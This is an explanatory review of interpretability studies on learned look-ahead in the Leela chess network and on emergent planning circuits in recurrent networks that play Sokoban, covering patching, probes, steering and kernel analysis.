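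Most of this research concerns Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) found that in some positions Leela's network represents a move it could make on its next turn and uses that representation to choose its current move. Later work found many positions where the network does this and still plays the wrong move.

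### A network trained to imitate a search

The full engine combines the network with an external search. The network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. In each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

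where Q is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after that move, P is the policy head's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it, and the result updates Q for every move along the way. The engine then plays the move it has tried most often.

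Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, so it processed each position once and returned move probabilities. But the network's policy head had been trained to predict how an earlier version's search divided its visits among the possible moves. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, for example, the target for that move was 0.75.

This training makes it less surprising that the network looks ahead. The visit counts depend on what happens several moves later, so a network can predict them better by working out some of those moves. The result doesn't show that look-ahead develops without a search to imitate, and networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error are a better test of that. But the target contains only the visits to each immediate move, not the follow-up moves the search found, so a network could have approximated it with a large collection of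 heuristics.

The network plays well without the search. A bot using a slightly smaller version of it has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess. Those ratings are below those of the best human players but far above those of most amateurs.

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It processes the 64 squares of the board, and each square has its own activations in every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. A move's final score depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares involved in those moves.

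### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In this research, a "move" is one turn by one player. The first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next turn.

In one puzzle, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without this third move, White would just lose a knight.

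Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a best line at least three moves long. To remove the easy ones, they discarded any puzzle where a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave more than 10% probability to any move the player needed to find. They also discarded puzzles where the full network gave any of those moves less than 50%, since there was little reason to expect the right line inside the network in those cases. Finally, they kept only puzzles where the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was fairly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

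Jenner and colleagues deliberately favoured positions that call for look-ahead, so their results can't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. Their selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved. The effects they found are generally weaker in the other 17%. They chose their filtering thresholds by inspecting puzzles, not by checking which thresholds gave the clearest results.

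### Changing one square at a time

Activation patching requires a second, nearly identical position in which the winning move no longer works. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn or relocating another piece. They kept those that cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network's. A change that affects only the stronger network's output is more likely to involve look-ahead than a simple heuristic.

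They then replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. The log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the knight puzzle, the two positions differed only at h6, so patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, where the rook will give checkmate two moves later. In the late layers, it came from patching g6, where the knight lands.

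The same sequence appeared on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues set aside the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, then took the largest effect from the remaining squares in each puzzle. These maximums averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one predicted square against whichever of 61 others had the largest effect.

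The square of the opponent's reply had no similar effect, even in puzzles where it differed from the first move's square. This is odd if the network works through the line one move at a time. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles were too obvious to need much computation, or that losing information about the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Heads that connect present and future moves

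For the checkmate on h4 to affect the choice of the knight move, information has to get from h4 to one of the knight's squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and patching L12H12 had a much larger effect than patching any other head.

A head has a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which determines how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in head L12H12 was for the flow from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a striking effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million such weights. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so information about the third move probably flows through other routes too. Zeroing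 the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect than zeroing the single weight, though it had a larger one in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares.

Other heads seem to compute which moves a piece could make after a future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows the knight's legal moves, 27 for the bishop and 29 for the rook. They blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece making that move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean blocking the rook heads at h4, so they could no longer pass on what a rook there would attack.

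The test used puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so that the third move still had consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking the flow from a random square, had little effect, which makes it unlikely that the intervention simply damaged the network.

### A probe for the third move

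Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on the way L12H12 compares pairs of squares. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first))

where h(y) holds the activations at square y, h(first) holds those at the first move's landing square, U and V are matrices learned in training, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score.

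The probe was right on 92% of puzzles it hadn't been trained on, using activations from after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. But a trained network also represents checks and threats in the current position, and a probe might infer the likely follow-up from those. The patching result makes the probe result more convincing because it shows that activations on the same square affect the choice of move.

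### Longer lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle, but patching the seventh's had only a small effect. A probe could predict the seventh move only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one, so Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

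The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. L12H12 was also more important in lines ending in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important in the other lines.

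Attention head L12H12 responded to much the same pattern of landing squares whether it occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that the network has learned something more general than tricks for the next turn. But Cruz found exceptions, and says the experiments can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Even within one network, the attention heads that matter can change with the conditions. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players at a rating given as input. The heads that mattered for knight forks were on average 0.88 layers deeper at a rating of 2500 than at 700, with the same weights. A tester who finds a planning circuit in one setting therefore needs to check that it works the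 same way in others.

### Look-ahead or search?

Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line of play and did not claim to have found search, which would require comparing several lines. Cruz looked for signs of such a comparison in puzzles where the network assigned each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The network also had to assign at least 70% to both moves that would follow, and the two lines had to use different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions.

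Patching the landing square of one line's *third* move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network rated each first move partly by its follow-up. But the effects were smaller than in the single-line experiments, and the four groups of puzzles contained between 36 and 111 examples each. The network could also be looking ahead along the two lines separately and comparing them only when it converts the final scores to probabilities. Those probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's score makes its rival more likely.

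In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4. They approximated every layer with a large set of simpler features, only 30 of which are active on a square at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing rook covers this square". For each candidate move, Lin and colleagues found the features whose removal most changed the move's probability and traced how those features affected one another.

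The two leading moves usually relied on different features. In the combined set of each move's 100 most influential features, an average of 7.05% were shared, falling to 1.63% when the network clearly preferred one move. In those cases, removing a feature changed later features in the same move's pathway by an average of 67.1%, compared with 1.8% in the other move's pathway.

The network therefore assesses candidate moves largely in parallel. Either a search or a collection of heuristics might do this, because each move's score comes from the activations on its starting and destination squares. Without external search, BT4's accuracy on checkmate puzzles fell from 99.6% for mate in one to 70.7% for mate in five, which takes nine moves counting both players' moves. These results don't establish whether the network searches internally either, because a network can often pick the right first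 move, especially a forcing check, without representing the other eight.

The evidence supports the claim that the network looks ahead, in some positions along two lines at once, but doesn't yet support search in the full sense. The experiments don't show that the network generates alternative replies for the opponent, and they could hardly have shown this, because the researchers selected puzzles with predictable replies. They also don't show that it evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines. The value head's estimate of the chance of winning is an obvious candidate for the explicit objective in Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, but none of these studies shows that the network applies that estimate to future positions while choosing a move.

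### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at failures in the same network. They used a version of the logit lens to find, for each layer, which move the network would play if it stopped there. To adapt the method to Leela, they set all later layers' contributions to zero but kept the rescaling steps that normally follow each layer.

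When stopped at an early layer, the network can still play chess, but badly. In a tournament between versions stopped at different layers (numbered 0 to 14), the rating rose from 351 for the input to 1,117 at layer 11, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Despite this overall improvement, there are many reversals. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output.

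In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by giving up the queen on f1. The probabilities of this move and of the two that finished highest in the output changed as follows:

| Move | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 66.5% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

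Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, to make sure it could finish the line.

Since a puzzle counts as forgotten if *any* intermediate layer prefers the right move, some layers may have done so by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, as it does in solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present when this effect was larger than that of 95% of patches to random squares, and 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test met this criterion. Zeroing the single L12H12 weight again lowered the right move's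 log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

These results show that look-ahead operates in most forgotten puzzles, but they show less clearly that it causes the middle layers to prefer the right move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. When they zeroed the L12H12 weight, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other weights. Zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. The true share of puzzles that depend on look-ahead may be higher, because the information can travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, heuristics may have been enough to rank the right move first.

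Once the right move is on the board, the value head can usually recognise the win that the policy head missed. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. But this doesn't mean the network had recognised the win when choosing. The value head put the chance of winning at 21.6% on average in the original position, compared with 75.6% after the right move. In the queen sacrifice, the two figures were 1.4% and 99.8%. The low estimates for the original position also count somewhat against an internal search guided by the value head's estimate, since the win should then have raised them.

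### A learned preference for safe play

Of the 8,648 puzzles with a forgotten move, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move is still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the change usually happens in the feed-forward step that follows, which processes each square separately.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network prefers to guard its king and avoid risk, which is sensible in most games but wrong in puzzles that require a sacrifice. To measure this preference, they used the formulas for king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older conventional chess engine, to calculate how each layer's preferred moves would change these quantities. Middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

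To test whether this preference was responsible, they steered the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations. They used 10,000 ordinary positions to find the direction that made the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. When they steered in the opposite direction at layer 13, the network again solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the direction and strength of steering on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5% (519 puzzles gained and 129 lost). Random directions did much worse.

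This is good evidence that cautious play contributes to the errors, but the 71.7% probably overstates how many it explains. In the separate set, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network hadn't solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Puzzles reward aggression, so a more aggressive network will solve some for that reason alone. However, Sandmann and colleagues found support for the original explanation when they steered at layer 2 instead. On the puzzles this recovered, the right move's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in its log odds came in the final layer, as one would expect if steering mainly weakened the override.

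Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target did not cause the forgetting. Positions like these were probably too rare in training for the network to learn the exceptions to a rule that usually works. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran the causal experiments on only one network.

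Lin and colleagues describe a similar error in BT4. White's queen could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the checkmating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raised the move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence, though this is a single position.

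### What the output leaves out

The network never plays the winning move in the forgotten puzzles, though a researcher who found look-ahead there might reasonably predict that it would. To show that a planning mechanism decides the output, she would have to remove that mechanism in the situations she cares about and count how often the chosen action changes. A fall in log odds is weaker evidence, since a move can become much less likely and still be chosen, or become less likely when the network was never going to choose it.

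A tester who saw only the moves could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network can't find these combinations. The external search brings most of them back. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move, depending on how many positions the search may examine and which layer supplies the move probabilities:

| Source of the probabilities | 1 position | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
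|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

The network alone scores zero by definition, because this set contains only puzzles it fails. When the engine can examine only eight positions, it solves more than half of them. Testing the network alone would therefore badly underestimate what it can do as part of a larger system.

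Testers can't solve this problem by reading a plan from the middle layers and ignoring the output. On the puzzles that the full network solves, layer 13's top move is correct only 76.7% of the time, so the last layer corrects many mistakes as well as introducing some. In another puzzle, layer 12 gave 51.7% probability to a losing rook move, though the full network found the winning knight sacrifice. A harmful plan found in a middle layer could likewise be one that later layers would discard.

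The rejected plan may still matter if something weakens the process that suppresses it, as steering did here. Sandmann and colleagues warn that unfamiliar or adversarial inputs might bring out hidden abilities in deployed models. They also cite studies of language models given false examples or a user's mistaken opinion, in which the right answer can be read from the middle layers but later layers replace it. Those studies didn't involve look-ahead, so it is not yet known whether language models override plans in the same way.

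## Sokoban networks: a plan read from activations and the circuit that builds it

The networks that researchers have trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban learned by trial and error alone, whereas Leela's network had a search to imitate.

A Sokoban player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. She moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. She can't pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never be moved out, and a box in the wrong place can seal off a part of the level she still needs. Suppose a target lies at the entrance to a corridor, with a box right next to it, and the corridor leads to another box and target. Pushing the near box onto the near target fills one target but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. She has to push that box out of the way first, and she will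 see this only if she thinks ahead.

### A recurrent network without a planner

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM). The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one move to the next, and model-free, meaning that nobody built in a simulator of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. In the standard set-up, it receives +10 for solving a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step.

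Most researchers have studied a version with three layers, each with a memory of 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The network updates its channels with kernels, small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from the values at that square and its eight neighbours. It applies the same kernels at every square. Before each move, it runs all three layers three times, and a small final network converts the last layer's memory into a move. The whole network has 1.29 million weights, about 1% as many as the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

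Guez and colleagues reported several signs of planning. The DRC learned from relatively little data, handled more boxes than there were in its training levels, and solved more levels when it had extra computing time before its first move. Researchers provide this time through thinking steps, in which they show the network the same board again, let its memory update, and ignore the move it outputs. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. Six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

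These signs are only suggestive. A kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, so detailed information takes several updates to cross the board. A network made entirely of heuristics could therefore also do better with more updates, as information from more of the level reached each square's memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also found no correlation between the thinking steps a level needed and its difficulty for A*, a standard search algorithm, measured by the number of positions A* examined to solve it.

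### Two facts about every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC that they had trained themselves. They guessed that the network would attach its plans to squares, and they trained probes to predict two facts about each one:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction in which the player will be moving when she next steps onto the square, or "never" if she won't step onto it again.
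- **Box push direction** is the direction in which a box will next leave the square, or "never" if no box will.

The researchers found the right answers by letting the network play the level to the end and looking back.

Their probes were linear, and the smallest used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. Most squares have the answer "never", so a lazy probe could be right most of the time. They therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Averaged over the five possible answers, the scores for the middle layer were:

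| What the probe predicts | Squares it can use | From the network | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The board probe does badly with one square because the content of a single square reveals little about where a box will go. Adding the eight neighbours doubles the board probe's scores but hardly changes the scores of the probe on the network's activations, so the network must store the direction of a future push at the square where the push will happen. The board probe is still a weaker baseline than the untrained network in the chess study, because even an untrained network's random kernels would mix some information about the surroundings into each square's activations.

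Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes with access to an entire layer predicted the move a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes of the board did. The plan seems to be closer to a set of directions attached to squares on the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The probe predicts which way a box will leave a given square but not when, which is easier than predicting the next 50 moves in order. Fifty steps is still much further ahead than the seven-move limit Cruz found for Leela's look-ahead, though a Sokoban player has no opponent to predict.

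Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows at successive moments and saw several routes growing at once, outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. A few updates later, they had switched to a longer route that left the way clear. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after play had begun, the arrows moved to a different route within a few steps. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels and stayed the same in others. Arrows also linked boxes to targets in levels with no player on the board, where the network could not move anything.

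### Sending the network the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affect behaviour by changing them. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

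| Route changed | Layer | Trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions often worked too, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert the network. But their success varied enormously between them, and the trained directions did far better on average. The decoded plans also changed to the long route, which suggests that the intervention altered the plan and not just the next move.

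These levels were simple and designed for the purpose. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction in which the network pushed a box, and succeeded 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, the new direction would have left the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. The same test on the player's own direction succeeded only 20.7% of the time. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

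Bush and colleagues built corridor levels like the one described above, with a tempting target at the entrance and another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box during the thinking steps, and the plan for the near box changed once the path reached the entrance. This is much better evidence of a link between the plan and the benefit of extra computation than the overall gain in solve rate, because it shows what happens during the extra steps and why longer corridors need more of them.

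Bush and colleagues looked for the same connection during training. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read the two facts about squares, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and copies with poorly formed plan representations didn't reliably benefit from thinking. This correlation alone is weak evidence, since many things improve together early in training. But copies whose decoded plans became more accurate *during* the thinking steps also gained more levels, which general improvement explains less naturally.

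### Pacing in circles

The trained network sometimes walks in a cycle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step carries a reward penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most of the cycles began in the first five steps. They argue that training favoured these cycles because they give the network time to improve its plan before it does anything irreversible.

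Several results support this. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at matching timesteps outside cycles. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

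They also retrained the network with the option of standing still. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the network did it, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. This is what we would expect if most cycles serve to gain computing time, though the researchers think some are accidental. A behavioural test of goal-directedness that scored each move by whether it brought a box closer to a target would count the steps in these cycles as mistakes, even though they make the network more likely to solve the level.

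### Channels that hold future moves

A probe shows that a plan is present in the activations, but not how the network builds it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that many channels contain the arrows directly, so no probe is needed to read them. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

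| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave a square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Mixtures of two or more directions |
| Next move | 8 | The move the network is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

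The researchers call the 59 channels in the first three groups path channels. Some are short-term and hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps, while others are long-term and hold moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan two pushes from the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, and then appears in a short-term channel.

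To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier computation and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by only 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the information the network needs to carry forward. The other channels may still be important, because the network can quickly recompute information such as its next move after it is erased.

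They also edited channels to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take, and compared the results with those of the 2024 probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, in the channels that spread it over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, in the channels that mark it at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels together | 88.1% |
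| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement (2024) | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement (2024) | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are not very informative, since these channels feed almost directly into the output. The result for box movement is more impressive because those channels represent the plan itself. Agent movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when the player was pushing one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also pick up channels that correlate with the plan without affecting behaviour. The gap is large for agent movement, but about the size of the margins of error for box movement.

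### How the kernels build a route

Once the researchers had located the plan in particular channels, they could read from the weights how one part of it gives rise to the next. Kernels that respond to the board start short route segments next to boxes and targets. Other kernels, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, lengthen these segments. If a box will move right from one square, it will then be on the next square to the right, so a forward kernel activates "box right" there too. A backward kernel works back from the target. If the last push moves a box right onto the target, an earlier push could have come from one square further left, so the kernel activates "box right" there. Turning kernels connect different channels, for example by activating "box right" at the square where a downward push ends. They are weaker than the forward and backward kernels, so routes tend to turn only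 when they can't continue straight.

Take a 3-by-3 area with columns a to c from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from top to bottom. A box stands on a1 and the target is c3. The player can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. In simplified form, the network's plan develops as follows:

| Stage | Squares active in "box down" | Squares active in "box right" |
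|---|---|---|
| Kernels start routes at the box and the target | a1, c2 | a1, b3 |
| Kernels extend them until they meet | a1, a2, c1, c2 | a1, b1, a3, b3 |
| One route wins | a1, a2 | a3, b3 |

At the second stage, both routes are complete. The forward kernel has carried "down" from a1 to a2, a turning kernel has added "right" at a3, and the backward kernel has reached a3 from the other end. The same has happened along the top and right-hand edges. The target contributes a negative value that stops the route from extending past c3.

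The box can leave a1 in only one direction, so the short-term channels for different directions compete. They reduce one another's activation at the same square, which makes a small advantage grow quickly. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded a level of this kind. Both routes were visible during the network's first step, and by the end of the second, "down" had suppressed "right" at the box. The extension kernels then spread this result along the routes. When the researchers set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The routes were equally good, and "down" won only because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than those for "right".

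Walls also produce negative values, which allow the network to abandon a dead end. In a 20-by-20 level, the route growing backwards from the target came to a junction, went straight on, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall then spread back along the route through the same extension kernels. As this part of the route weakened, the other branch at the junction became active and eventually met the route growing from the box. To test this explanation, the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive. The dead end stayed active, and the network's plan went straight through the wall.

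They repeated this check on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels, but only 48.9% of the time in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the fact that short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, including the competition between directions.

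These kernels amount to part of a world model because they encode where a push will move a box and that a box can't enter a wall. Unlike Richens and colleagues' extraction procedure, this analysis also shows that the network uses the model to plan.

### Other networks and larger levels

The detailed account comes from one network, but Taufeeque and colleagues also checked four others they had trained from different random starting points. Using an automatic method, they found short- and long-term path channels in all four, with an average of about 27 box movement channels and 7 agent movement channels per network. The extension kernels also appeared in all four, and most showed clear competition between directions. On the original network, the automatic labels for path channels matched the manual ones only moderately well, with an F1 score of 74%, so the counts are approximate.

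Bush and colleagues found evidence of the same two facts about squares in DRCs of other shapes and in a network with no memory. In the network without memory, the box plan became clearer over roughly the first 10 layers and the player's path over roughly the first 16, as if successive layers served as successive updates. This evidence is preliminary and doesn't show that these networks use the same kernels.

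An account of a mechanism is more convincing if it helps fix a failure. The network trained only on 10-by-10 levels, and on much larger ones its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that the kernels were too weak to sustain a longer route, so they multiplied the weights that update the channels by a constant. They also replaced the final part of the network, which accepts only 10-by-10 boards, with a small probe that reads off the next move. With these changes and no further training, the network solved a 40-by-40 level it had previously failed.

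The paper is inconsistent about how much scaling this took. The main text gives a factor of 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. Either way, the repair is fragile, and the scaled networks still fail on even larger levels.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, which fits the small effect of erasing the 37 channels outside the plan. But that experiment erased only what the channels had stored, and it erased the unlabeled channels together with the object and next-move channels.

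The labelled channels are not fully explained either. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the future moves, the correlation with the real activations averaged 0.66 for box movement channels and 0.48 for combined ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because a linear prediction misses rejected routes and gradual changes. Most of the individual kernels that extend downward routes don't match the ideal pattern exactly, although the kernels look tidy when averaged.

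Some of the network's behaviour is also unexplained. It may push one box part of the way, switch to another and then return to the first, which saves steps, but the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change which plan the network selects, and they couldn't find out why. These gaps don't undermine the claim that the network plans, because demonstrating one planning mechanism is enough to establish it. They would be a much bigger obstacle to proving that a network has no such mechanism.

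### Whether this is search

The three studies differ on whether the network plans by searching. Bush and colleagues conclude that its planning closely resembles a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2024, with low confidence, that it does not search, because they could not find any representation of how good each plan was. After tracing the kernels, Taufeeque and colleagues described activation strength as something like that representation. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activation.

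The network clearly generates several action sequences and chooses among them, which meets two of the requirements for search and goes beyond what the chess studies established. In the level with two equally good routes, both were present at the same time, and one suppressed the other.

The network's evaluation of routes, the remaining requirement, is much cruder. In one experiment, the researchers gave the network a memory that already contained two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. So the network doesn't compare the lengths of routes, even though each extra step reduces its reward. It normally chooses short routes because they connect to the target sooner. Its activations do distinguish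 routes that reach a target from those that hit a wall, which is a form of evaluation, but its choice between two workable routes depends largely on which connects first, not on a comparison of outcomes.

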